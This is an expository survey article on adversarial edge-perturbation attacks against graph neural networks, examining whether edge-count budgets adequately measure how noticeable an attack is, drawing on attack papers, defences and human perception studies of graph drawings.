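# When is a change to a graph noticeable? Edge counts and other measures of adversarial perturbations

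## Attacks on graphs and the rule that they should go unnoticed

A graph is a set of items (nodes) and the connections between pairs of them (edges). Social networks, citation records and financial transactions all take this form. An adversarial attack deliberately changes a graph, usually by adding or removing a few edges, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies some of the nodes. Researchers normally require the change to go unnoticed, and most enforce this by limiting the number of edges the attacker may change. Since the first papers on the subject, in 2018, researchers have questioned whether this limit keeps changes unnoticed, but they still have not agreed on a replacement.

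### Graphs and node classification

A graph of $N$ nodes can be represented by an $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. Most graphs in this literature are undirected, meaning that an edge from $i$ to $j$ is also an edge from $j$ to $i$, so $A$ is symmetric. A second matrix, $X$, holds the node features, one row per node. In Cora, a citation graph used in many of the experiments, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which words each paper contains.

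Node classification means inferring the classes of most nodes from the known classes of a few. In Cora, the class is a paper's research topic, and a typical experiment uses the topics of 10% of the papers for training.

A graph neural network (GNN) does this by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. In the widely used graph convolutional network (GCN), one layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right).$$

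The first input $H^{(0)}$ is the feature matrix $X$. The matrix $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix with 1s added along the diagonal, so that each node counts as its own neighbour, and $\tilde D$ holds the resulting edge counts, which scale the sum so that well-connected nodes do not dominate it. The layer then multiplies by learned weights $W^{(l)}$ and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$. After two such layers, the prediction for a node depends on everything within two steps of it. This helps because a paper's neighbours are usually about the same topic. But it also lets an attacker change the prediction for a node without touching that node's own features or edges, as Zügner and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*.

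Much of the argument over noticeability concerns a few properties of a node's surroundings. The degree of a node is its number of edges, so a paper linked to four others has degree 4. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves connected. Four neighbours make six pairs, so if two of those pairs are connected, the coefficient is one third. Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to resemble each other. If three of the paper's four neighbours are on its own topic, its homophily by class is three quarters. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead measures homophily from features, as the cosine similarity between a node's feature vector and a degree-weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors. The score is 1 if a paper's neighbours contain exactly the same words as it does, and 0 if they share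 none of its words.

### Kinds of attack

An attacker can flip edges (add absent ones or remove existing ones), alter node features, or inject new nodes and connect them to the old ones. Injection suits a spammer who can open fake accounts but cannot edit anyone else's. Most research, including most work on noticeability, concerns edge flips. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) cautions that a real adversary may not be free to rewrite arbitrary edges. In some settings, though, changing edges takes little effort. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a credit model that rates people partly by their connections, which a criminal could mislead by befriending people with good credit.

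A targeted attack tries to change the classification of particular nodes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced the best-known one, Nettack. The paper distinguishes direct attacks, which alter the target node itself, from influencer attacks, which alter only other nodes. A fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the classification of another is carrying out an influencer attack.

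A single change to a graph can be enough to make a model misclassify a node. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on nodes that a GCN had classified correctly. The targets included both high-degree and low-degree nodes, and both confident and barely correct predictions. With one change allowed per target, the strongest attack on Cora made the GCN misclassify 32% of the targets. A naive baseline that picks edges by node degree and features, without using gradients, reached 13%. Against GNNGuard, a model with a built-in defence, no attack in the same setting exceeded 9%. High-degree nodes were harder to attack.

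A global attack tries to lower a model's accuracy across the whole graph. The standard example is Metattack, by Zügner and Günnemann. When Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) ran it for their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, changes amounting to 5% of Cora's edges cut a GCN's accuracy from 83.1% to 76.7%, and changes amounting to 25% cut it to 38.4%.

Attacks also differ in when they change the graph. An evasion attack changes it after training, while the model's weights stay fixed, and a poisoning attack changes it before training, so that the model learns from corrupted data. Zügner and colleagues regard poisoning as the more natural case for node classification, because the nodes to be classified are already in the graph during training, so changing the graph means retraining the model.

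Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In the common gray-box setting, the attacker sees the graph and the training labels but not the model, and trains a surrogate model to find out which edges matter. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows which defence or noticeability measure they will face, and designs the attack with that knowledge.

### The attacker's problem

Write $G=(A,X)$ for the clean graph and $\hat G=(\hat A,\hat X)$ for the attacked one. For an attack that changes only edges, so that $\hat X = X$, the attacker's problem is

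$$\min_{\hat G}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat A-A\|_0\le 2\Delta\quad\text{and}\quad U(\hat G\mid G)\le\delta,$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the GNN with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is a number that falls as the model does worse, such as the negative of the classification loss. The second line describes training. Setting $G'=G$ gives an evasion attack. Setting $G'=\hat G$ gives a poisoning attack, which is harder to compute because every candidate change to the graph also changes the trained model.

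The first constraint is the budget $\Delta$, the largest number of edge flips allowed. The $l_0$ norm $\|\hat A-A\|_0$ is the number of entries in which the two matrices differ. A budget may cover the whole graph (global) or the edges at one node (local). Under the second constraint, a noticeability measure $U$, which should be high when a perturbation is easy to detect, must not exceed a limit $\delta$. Jo and colleagues state the problem with both constraints, but most papers include only the first.

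The factor of 2 comes from symmetry. Adding an edge between nodes 2 and 5 of an undirected graph changes both $A_{25}$ and $A_{52}$ from 0 to 1, so one flip alters two entries. Zügner and Günnemann therefore note that a budget of $\Delta$ becomes $2\Delta$ in the $l_0$ norm. Other papers avoid the doubling by summing differences over only half of the matrix. Zügner and colleagues did this in 2018, and *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) does it for attacks on methods that find groups in a network. As a result, the same inequality can allow different numbers of flips in different papers.

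The attack rate is the number of changed edges as a share of the edges in the clean graph. It avoids this problem because the factor of 2 cancels. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), a paper on cleaning attacked graphs, sets its limit as an attack rate. The version of Cora that Jin and colleagues used has 5,069 edges, so an attack rate of 5% allows 253 flips, which alter 506 matrix entries. Metattack added 226 edges and removed 27.

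No attacker can try every set of changes that such a budget allows, since the number of possibilities grows roughly as $N^{2\Delta}$. Metattack instead searches greedily. It treats the entries of the adjacency matrix as continuous numbers, calculates how a slight change in each one would affect the attack loss after training, and flips the edge with the largest predicted effect. It then repeats the calculation on the altered graph until the budget runs out. If there are further limits, the algorithm skips any flip that would break them and takes the best permitted one. Zügner and Günnemann did not allow flips that would leave a node without edges or greatly change the distribution of degrees. They justified the second limit by saying that people would very likely notice such a change.

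### Where the rule comes from

The requirement that an attack be small came from research on images. In that field, as Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) recount in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, an adversarial example is a small perturbation that changes the model's prediction without changing the picture's content. Researchers usually measure the perturbation's size with a norm on the pixel values, as a proxy for a judgment anyone could make by looking, that the altered picture looks the same as the original and shows the same thing.

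In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) separate indistinguishable perturbations, which a person comparing the result with the original could not detect, from content-preserving ones, which may be obvious as long as the picture still shows the same thing. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match only needs to preserve the content. They can crop the video or film it off a television screen to get past an automatic copyright filter, and viewers will put up with it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would strictly need indistinguishable perturbations and found no compelling case, although being harder to spot often helps.

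They also doubted that the norm measures perception well. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye, but for most images it is a large one in any of the usual norms. A small enough norm does guarantee that a picture looks the same to a person, and so that the person sees the same thing in it. Because a tight enough bound meets both conditions, image researchers often didn't need to separate them.

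On graphs, a change that is hard to notice can still alter which label is correct for a node. Suppose a paper in a citation graph has two edges, both to papers on machine learning, and an attacker replaces them with edges to two papers on genetics. That takes four flips, which could easily escape attention among thousands of edges. But if a paper's topic shows in what it cites, the graph now gives good reason to classify this one under genetics, and a model that does so has not made an error. Conversely, if a social-network account gains a thousand friends overnight, a moderator would spot the change immediately, but the account still belongs to the same person.

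Dai and colleagues gave two versions of their definition of an attack in 2018. The first requires that a gold-standard classifier, one assumed to give the true answer, assign the target to the same class before and after the change. The second is for cases where no such classifier exists, which they say is common. It allows fewer than $m$ changed edges and no new edges between nodes that were more than $b$ steps apart in the clean graph. They justify these limits by noting that in a friendship network, it looks suspicious to add or delete many friends in a short time, or to befriend someone with whom one has no friends in common. They had introduced the rule to protect the true class, but this justification is about avoiding detection. A year later, Zügner and Günnemann presented their edge budget purely as a way to keep the attack undiscovered. Limits on the number of changed edges were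 thus used both to preserve the true class and to avoid detection, though a limit that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

### The search for a better measure

Zügner and colleagues warned in 2018 that a budget alone "might not be enough", since a complicated dataset may need a large one and the attacked graph should still look realistic. Jin and colleagues went further in 2020, writing that people cannot easily tell whether a change to a graph is imperceptible and that the $l_0$ constraint is "definitely not enough". They called finding a concise measure a matter "of great urgency". Another survey, *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* by Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), states the general requirement that some distance between the clean and attacked graphs stay below a threshold. It leaves the choice of distance open, on the grounds that the right one depends on the task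 and on what the attack requires of the attacker.

Counting changes remains common practice. Ngo and colleagues still define the permitted attacks by a single budget for edge and feature changes. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), on attacks that distort a model's confidence, treats an attack as stealthy if it changes a limited number of edges, and tests budgets from half to twice the average degree. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) caps the number of changed edges and the amount of changed text, but it also derives a limit on how much the graph's overall homophily can change under those caps. This limit supports counting, at least when a defender would check homophily and the changes are few.

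Other recent work treats the edge count as too weak a constraint. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) reports that edge attacks substantially alter the graph's structure and leave anomalies that a defender could exploit. It suggests explicitly constraining the attacker on properties such as the clustering coefficient. For node injection, *PEANUT* (2026) cites earlier evidence that matching injected nodes to the homophily around them makes them less noticeable while still letting the attack succeed.

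Most of the proposed measures address the first of the two conditions, that the attack stay undetected. Statistical tests compare a property such as the degree distribution before and after the attack, and treat the attack as unnoticeable if the difference is not significant. Graph distances can weight edges differently, so that flipping an edge that matters more to the structure counts as a larger change. Jo and colleagues train a model to tell the attacker's edges from the original ones, and score a perturbation by how well the model does this. Gosch and colleagues address the other condition by using a reference classifier as a stand-in for the truth to check whether a node's real class has survived the change.

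## Why people cannot easily judge a changed graph

People can check by eye whether two pictures look alike. In 2018, Zügner and colleagues gave two reasons why this is much harder for graphs. Edges are discrete, so an attacker cannot make an infinitesimally small change, and large graphs are hard to inspect visually.

An attack on a photograph can shift every pixel by one brightness level out of 256, which hardly any viewer would see. An edge is either present or absent, so the smallest possible change, as Jo and colleagues point out, is to insert or delete a whole edge. If a paper in a citation graph has two edges, deleting one removes half of its neighbourhood. People may still overlook such a change, but researchers can't guarantee this by setting a tight enough limit, as they can with images, because any limit that permits an attack on a graph permits a change that someone looking at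 the right node could see.

The second reason is the size of the graphs. PubMed, one of the citation graphs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, has 19,717 nodes. Its adjacency matrix, drawn as a grid, would have 389 million cells, while a 4K screen has about 8 million pixels.

### Drawing a graph

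People usually look at a graph as a node-link diagram, with circles for nodes and lines for edges. The adjacency matrix does not determine where the circles go, so a layout program sets their positions. A force-directed program, for example, treats the edges as springs and searches for an arrangement with low energy. An added edge acts as another spring and can move nodes that the attacker never touched. Layout programs also use randomness, so the same graph can look different on two runs. Soni, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *The Perception of Graph Properties in Graph Layouts*, drew every graph in their experiments 20 times with each program to reduce the effect of this randomness.

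Before-and-after pictures are an unreliable way to judge how much a graph has changed. Guckes, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Detected Differences in Directed Acyclic Graphs*, kept existing nodes in place when they drew two versions of a graph, because moving a node makes the graph look more changed than it is. People also overlook real changes, so Guckes and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which differences a viewer would detect. Software could then point out the rest.

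### Experiments with drawn graphs

Soni and colleagues measured how much two graphs must differ before people notice the difference. They recruited 588 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 312 judged density, the share of all possible edges that are present. Each participant saw two graphs of 100 nodes side by side and chose the denser one. The next pair differed less after a correct answer and more after a wrong one, until the pairs settled at the just-noticeable difference, where the participant could tell the two graphs apart about 75% of the time.

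In force-directed drawings, the just-noticeable difference in density was about 0.036 for graphs with a density near 0.2. A 100-node graph of that density has 990 of 4,950 possible edges, so a difference of 0.036 is roughly 177 edges, or 18% of those present. Soni and colleagues found similar results for the other two layouts they tried. By comparison, when Metattack changed 5% of Cora's edges, it raised the total by only 4%. An attacker who deletes as many edges as they add does not change the density.

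However, the experiment does not show that people would miss 177 added edges. Soni and colleagues generated the two graphs in each pair separately, so participants were judging an overall property and had no particular new edge to look for. Someone comparing two versions of the same graph has more information to use.

The other 276 participants judged the average clustering coefficient in graphs with 100 nodes and 194 edges. How easily they noticed a difference depended partly on the layout. Around a coefficient of 0.5, the just-noticeable difference was about 0.25 in force-directed drawings and about 0.17 in drawings made by multidimensional scaling, which places nodes so that distances on the page roughly match the number of steps between them. Soni and colleagues left out a third layout, with all nodes on a circle, because even large differences in clustering were hard to see in it.

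Wallner, Pohl and colleagues, in *Influence of Shape, Density, and Edge Crossings*, tested a task closer to spotting an attacker's edges. They showed 40 participants pairs of graph drawings, one above the other. The original graphs had 37 to 100 nodes, and the upper graph in each pair had up to four additions (new edges, or new nodes with an edge). Participants had one minute per pair to mark every difference.

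The odds that a participant noticed a change were about four times as high if it introduced a new edge crossing. In the densest areas of a drawing, the odds were an eighth of those in sparse areas. Participants also became less sure that they had found everything as the graphs grew. On a scale from 1 (very certain) to 5 (very uncertain), their average rating rose from 1.4 for the smallest original graph to 2.6 for the largest.

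These conditions were favourable because the participants could see the original graph and knew that there was something to find, and nobody had chosen the changes to mislead a classifier. A large graph, however, may have few sparse areas. Soni and colleagues note that many layouts turn into a "hairball" as the number of nodes increases.

Other experiments have tested which graphs look similar to people, a notion that Jo and colleagues call vague and subjective. In *Visual Similarity Perception of Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Ballweg, Pohl and colleagues (2017) gave 20 volunteers 69 drawings on paper and asked them to group the similar ones. Each graph had six to nine nodes, arranged in levels like a family tree. The volunteers grouped them mainly by the number of levels, the number of nodes on each level and the overall shape. Adding an edge between two existing nodes can leave all three unchanged,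 so a graph may look similar after an attack that strongly affects a GNN's output.

People also find it hard to rank graphs by similarity. *What Would a Graph Look Like in This Layout?* (2017) describes a pilot study in which participants struggled to rank nine graphs by their similarity to a target, because after the first few, the remaining graphs bore little resemblance to it. In the main study, participants picked only the three most similar graphs and decided for themselves what "similar" meant.

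The graphs in these experiments are much smaller than the ones that researchers attack. Soni et al., Wallner et al. and Ballweg et al. used graphs with at most 100 nodes. *The Perception of Stress in Graph Drawings* (2024) used 10 to 50 and warned that its results may not hold for larger graphs. PubMed has about 200 times as many nodes as the largest of these graphs, and OGBN-Arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, has about 1,700 times as many. OGBN-Arxiv is also about 2,500 times less dense than the sparsest graphs in the density experiment. The thresholds from these experiments therefore do not carry over to the graphs that researchers attack. The experiments make it plausible that people would do worse on a whole citation network, but none of them tested one.

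### Reading both ends of an edge

An inspector can check part of a graph without drawing it if the nodes come with something to read. A moderator who suspects one account can open its profile and those of its friends, and a librarian can read two papers and ask why one would cite the other. Researchers call a graph whose nodes carry text, such as titles and abstracts, a text-attributed graph.

So far, researchers have mostly used language models to read the nodes' texts. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the texts of two connected nodes, told it that attackers add irrelevant edges, and asked for a relevance score from 1 to 6. Filtering by these scores removed 91% of the 1,053 edges that Metattack had added to Cora. They then trained a smaller model on GPT-4's answers. It detected 82% of the attackers' edges on average over five datasets, but only 51% to 63% on PubMed. All the papers in PubMed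 are about diabetes, so any two of them may look related.

In *S-GAP*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a similar six-point scale to compare attackers' edges with genuine ones, counting a score of 5 or 6 as high plausibility. The table gives the percentage of edges that scored this high when an attacker may add or remove at most two edges per target. Nettack and Metattack choose edges without regard to the wording of the texts. BadGraph and S-GAP also rewrite the target's text to match its new edges.

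| Edges | Cora | PubMed | OGBN-Arxiv | OGBN-Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 66.9 | 87.1 | 63.9 | 52.4 |
| Nettack | 4.9 | 6.4 | 29.0 | 4.5 |
| Metattack | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| BadGraph | 41.6 | 46.5 | 24.5 | 22.6 |
| S-GAP | 44.9 | 46.9 | 42.1 | 35.3 |

All four attacks had the same edge budget, yet the share of plausible edges on Cora ranged from almost none to nearly half. When S-GAP instead injected a new node and wrote its text, 69.4% of its edges on Cora were rated highly plausible, slightly more than among the genuine edges. But these injections changed the predictions for only 3% to 7% of the targets, depending on the model under attack, compared with 45% to 51% when S-GAP modified the target itself. Injection also did not make every attack more plausible, since BadGraph's share of plausible edges on Cora fell to 0.2%.

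Many genuine edges in the table also look doubtful. A third of Cora's own edges were not rated highly plausible, nor were nearly half of those in OGBN-Products, a graph of products. Suppose a reader with the same judgment checked the copy of Cora in which Metattack had changed 5% of the edges, and flagged every edge that was not highly plausible. If the ratings carried over, the reader would flag nearly all of the 226 added edges but also about 1,670 genuine ones, so only about one flag in eight would be right. Flagging only the least plausible edges would catch fewer genuine edges by mistake but might miss more of the added ones.

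Reading edges also does little to reveal deletions. A deleted edge leaves no pair of texts to read, so a search for missing edges has to consider every pair of nodes. Zhang and colleagues estimated that checking all pairs in PubMed with GPT-4 would cost about $9.72 million. The difficulty of finding deletions matters less because most attacks add more edges than they delete. But even the existing edges are too many for a person to read. OGBN-Arxiv has 1,166,243 edges, and reading them at a minute each would take nearly ten years of full-time work.

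An adaptive attacker can choose to add only edges that look plausible. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PubMed by allowing only malicious edges that their trained model scored at 4 or higher. At an attack rate of 10%, the accuracy of an undefended GCN still fell from 85.6% to 81.5%. They describe such edges as less aggressive than implausible ones, so this restriction weakens the attack somewhat.

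It is unclear how well these scores match human judgment. The nearest evidence comes from *GDGB* (2025), a benchmark for generating text-attributed graphs. Five annotators rated 50 newly generated nodes and their interactions for naturalness, plausibility and fit with the platform. On film data from IMDB, the edges averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 out of 5, depending on the language model that generated them. People evidently accept many machine-made edges, but these were generated to look realistic, without the added requirement of misleading a classifier.

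*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people on whether images had been adversarially altered. Each set of 50 images contained ten originals and four altered versions of each, with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255, so the researchers could relate each limit to how often people noticed the change. A literature search found no study that asked people to spot adversarial edges in a graph, and therefore no similar data for edge budgets. *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation* (2023) reports "no apparent noticeable difference" between a graph and its rewired version, but it bases this on their similar degree distributions rather than on human judgment.

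## Counting changed edges: the case for the budget and where it fails

Nobody can read through a whole citation network, so most researchers limit the number of changed edges, which a program can check instantly. Keeping this budget small does not guarantee that people would miss the change, but the budget has practical advantages, and some researchers who know its faults have chosen to keep it.

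### What the budget is good for

Anyone who has both versions of a graph can count the changed edges without choosing a model, a significance level or a way of drawing the graph. A limit on this count is also easy to build into an attack. Metattack stops after $\Delta$ flips. Attacks based on projected gradient descent (PGD) treat each possible flip as a number between 0 and 1, and adjust all these numbers together to increase the model's error. If their sum exceeds the budget, the attack lowers them all by the same amount, stopping each at 0, until the sum fits. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, note that this correction is easy to compute when the only limit is on the whole graph. Adding a limit at every node makes the problem hard, and they could solve it only approximately.

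Researchers can also prove guarantees about a budget. In the same paper, the researchers used sparse smoothing, which classifies 100,000 random variants of a graph and takes a majority vote. Each variant is made by deleting each edge with a probability of 60% and adding each absent edge with a probability of 1%. If one class wins by a large enough margin, no attacker can overturn the vote by adding fewer than a certain number of edges (at a 5% significance level). On Citeseer, another citation graph, only 1.7% of an ordinary GCN's predictions were both correct and guaranteed against any three added edges. The figure was 69.1% for GPRGNN, a more flexible model that the researchers had trained on attacked graphs.

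Such a guarantee covers every choice of three edges, including choices that anyone would spot. It therefore also covers an attacker who has to preserve the degree distribution or pass some other test, and the defender doesn't need to know which test. This is probably the best argument for the budget. But an attack that succeeds within the budget may still be conspicuous, and a guarantee against three changed edges doesn't cover ten well-disguised ones.

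The count is also a rough measure of the attacker's effort. If every new edge is a friend request that a stranger has to accept, twenty edges take about twice as much work as ten. The measure is rough because some edges are harder to change than others. An attacker can easily connect two of their own accounts, but usually can't delete a friendship between two other people.

A shared budget also lets researchers compare defences. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 49 defences and tested seven of them with adaptive attacks. On average, robustness scores were 40% lower than under attacks designed for an undefended GCN, and almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN.

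To avoid relying on a single budget, they plotted each model's accuracy $c(b)$ against the budget $b$ and measured the area under the curve. For global attacks they needed a place to stop, since accuracy keeps falling even at unreasonably large budgets. They chose the budget $b_0$ at which the model does no better than one that ignores the edges altogether, whose accuracy is $a_{\text{MLP}}$:

$$\text{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db.$$

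They then rescaled the result so that 100% means perfect accuracy. Beyond $b_0$, a defender would do better to ignore the graph. This makes $b_0$ a principled end point for a robustness test, but it depends on how useful the graph still is, not on whether anyone would notice the attack.

Even percentages are not always comparable across papers. Mujkanovic and colleagues express a global budget as a share of all edges in the graph. The adversarial-training paper expresses it as a share of half the summed degrees of the target nodes, and the test set contained a tenth of all nodes. If those nodes have typical degrees, a 10% budget in the adversarial-training paper allows about as many flips as a 1% budget in Mujkanovic and colleagues' paper.

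### Why Mujkanovic and colleagues rejected the degree test

In 2018, Zügner and colleagues proposed that an attack should also keep the degree distribution looking the same. Mujkanovic and colleagues considered this test but decided to limit only the number of edge flips. They regard unnoticeability mainly as a proxy for keeping a node's true label the same, and they gave three objections to using the degree distribution for this purpose. It is only one, arbitrary property by which two graphs can differ. It describes the whole graph, and how it relates to any particular node's class is unclear. And in earlier experiments by Zügner and Günnemann, enforcing it hardly weakened attacks, so Mujkanovic and colleagues saw it as something like an extra, weak defence. They also wanted to be consistent with other papers, most of which limit only the number of flips.

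Their first two objections to the test also apply to the global edge count. It is a single property of the whole graph, and knowing that an attacker changed 5% of the edges does not show whether a given paper still belongs to its old topic. The third objection, that the test would barely change the results, supports leaving it out when the aim is to find a defence's worst case. But it also means that including the test would barely weaken an attack meant to look realistic. The remaining argument, consistency, is a good reason to use the edge count when comparing defences, but it is not evidence that small counts go unnoticed.

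### Budgets for single nodes

An attacker can use a global budget anywhere in the graph. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch and colleagues give the example of a version of Cora with 5,278 edges, where a 5% budget allows 263 flips. That is enough to replace both edges of 65 papers in the graph that have only two, or to connect a single paper to 263 others.

A local budget instead limits the flips at each node, usually in proportion to its degree. With a local budget of 70%, an attacker may make seven flips at a node with ten edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested targets with 1 to 25 edges and allowed up to twice as many flips as the target had edges. They scaled the budget by degree to treat low-degree and high-degree nodes fairly, and found that the number of flips needed to change a prediction was usually proportional to the degree.

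Researchers disagree about how large a local budget should be. The adversarial-training paper sets it at half the degree, rounded down, for most graphs, while *Revisiting Robustness* uses budgets up to the degree plus two. Half the degree allows 0 flips at a node with one edge and 5 at a node with ten edges. The degree plus two allows 3 and 12, and twice the degree allows 2 and 20.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that any budget fixed in advance will be wrong for most nodes. If it is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the attacker makes unnecessary changes that are easier to detect. Their attack, MiBTack, therefore searches for the smallest sufficient number of flips at each target $v$:

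$$\min_{\delta_v}\ \|\delta_v\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(v)_{y}-\max_{c\neq y} f(v)_c<0.$$

Here $\delta_v$ is a list of 0s and 1s marking which of the target's possible edges to flip, $f(v)_c$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $c$ after the flips, and $y$ is the true class. The condition means that the model assigns some wrong class a higher probability than the true one. Because $\delta_v$ covers only one row of the adjacency matrix, each flip counts once.

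MiBTack starts with a trial budget and uses PGD to look for the most damaging flips within it. It lowers the budget if these flips change the prediction and raises it if they don't. The budget moves back and forth across the point where the attack just succeeds, in smaller and smaller steps.

The researchers attacked 250 nodes in each of four graphs, and all the attacks on a GCN succeeded. The attacks needed an average of 1.3 flips per target on Cora, 1.4 on PubMed, 1.8 on Citeseer and 7.8 on Polblogs, a much denser graph of links between political blogs. Nodes with more edges tended to need more flips, but many needed fewer than half as many flips as they had neighbours.

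Fixed budgets did worse, as the researchers had predicted. On Polblogs, against the APPNP model, two attacks with budgets set to each target's degree used 7,125 flips, and at least 13% of the targets were still classified correctly. MiBTack changed every prediction with 5,494 flips, an average of 22 per target. That average is nearly three times as high as against the GCN, so the minimum depends on the model as well as on the node. A better search might also find a smaller minimum than MiBTack did.

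An attack that flips slightly more edges can be harder to detect. MiBTack had used as few flips as it could for each attack, but most of the attacks failed when the researchers tried the same altered graphs on a defended model that first filters out edges between nodes with few features in common. Accuracy on the Cora targets rose from 0 to about 70%. When the researchers restricted the search to pairs of nodes that would pass the filter, the attack worked again with only slightly more flips.

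### Equal counts, unequal changes

A graph of six nodes is enough to show how much a count can leave out. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and an edge between 3 and 4 joins them. Nodes 1, 2, 5 and 6 each have two neighbours, which are connected, so their clustering coefficient is 1. Node 3 has three neighbours (1, 2 and 4), which make three pairs, and only the pair 1–2 is connected, so its coefficient is 1/3. The same goes for node 4. The average is

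$$\frac{1+1+\tfrac13+\tfrac13+1+1}{6}\approx 0.78.$$

An attacker with a budget of one flip might make any of the changes in this table. By the usual convention, a node with only one neighbour has a coefficient of 0.

| Flip | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Remove 3–4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
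| Add 1–6 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.56 |
| Remove 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 |

Each flip changes two matrix entries, so all three have an $l_0$ norm of 2 and an attack rate of one in seven. Yet removing 3–4 splits the graph in two and raises the average clustering to its maximum, while removing 1–2 keeps the graph connected but halves the average clustering. If each triangle is a class, removing 3–4 would help a classifier because it removes the only edge between the classes. Adding 1–6 would give the classifier a second misleading edge.

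In a graph of thousands of nodes, flipping one edge barely changes the average. But an attacker with a budget of several hundred flips can keep choosing the same kind, and the differences add up.

The same number of edge flips also changes a low-degree node's neighbourhood proportionally more than a high-degree node's. Two flips can delete both edges of a degree-2 node, and four can replace them with edges to other nodes. At a hub with 98 edges, two deletions remove about 2% of the neighbourhood.

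The same difference appears in the arithmetic of a GCN. In one layer, a new edge between a target $u$ and another node $v$ has the weight

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_u+2)(d_v+2)}},$$

where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are their degrees before the attack. One of the added 2s is for the new edge and the other is for the node itself, which counts as its own neighbour. If both nodes have degree 2, the weight is $1/\sqrt{4\cdot4}=0.25$. If the target is a hub with 98 edges, it is $1/\sqrt{100\cdot4}=0.05$, a fifth as much.

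Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, estimate the strength of each possible new edge by multiplying this weight by a measure of how differently the model classifies the two nodes. By this estimate, the most damaging edges join a low-degree target to a low-degree node of a different class. The analysis covers only added edges, in graphs where most neighbours share a class. It concerns damage to the model, not detection, but it shows that attacks that each add one edge can differ greatly in the damage they do.

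### Measurements on attacked graphs

In 2020, Jin and colleagues measured how attacks change the structure of real graphs. The table shows the clustering coefficient of three graphs as Metattack changed more of their edges.

| Attack rate | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.2376 | 0.2228 | 0.2132 | 0.2071 | 0.1983 | 0.1943 |
| Citeseer | 0.1711 | 0.1616 | 0.1565 | 0.1523 | 0.1483 | 0.1467 |
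| Polblogs | 0.3203 | 0.2719 | 0.2825 | 0.2851 | 0.2877 | 0.2723 |

On Cora and Citeseer, the coefficient falls steadily, by 18% and 14% in total, probably because of the kind of edge that Metattack adds. At an attack rate of 5%, most of the added edges joined nodes of different classes with very dissimilar features, and most of the deleted edges had joined nodes of the same class. A new neighbour from a distant part of the graph is unlikely to be connected to the existing ones. If a paper has four neighbours and a coefficient of one third, two of the six pairs of neighbours are connected. If it then gains a fifth neighbour that is connected to none of the others, two of ten pairs are connected, and the coefficient drops to one fifth.

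Jin and colleagues concluded that the clustering coefficient decreases as the attack rate rises, but on Polblogs it drops sharply at 5%, climbs until 20% and then falls again. It is almost the same after a 5% attack as after a 25% attack, although the GCN's accuracy is 74% after the first and 53% after the second. Someone who checked only the clustering coefficient could tell that both graphs differed from the original, but not which attack was larger.

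They also measured the rank of the adjacency matrix, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. If two papers each have only one edge, and both edges lead to the same third paper, their rows are identical and together add only one to the rank. Adding an edge from one of them to a fourth paper makes the rows differ, which can raise the rank. On Cora, the rank rose from 2,192 to 2,263 at an attack rate of 5% and to 2,321 at 25%. On Polblogs, it rose from 1,060 to 1,197. On Citeseer, it rose from 1,778 to 1,902 at 20%, then fell to 1,888 at 25%.

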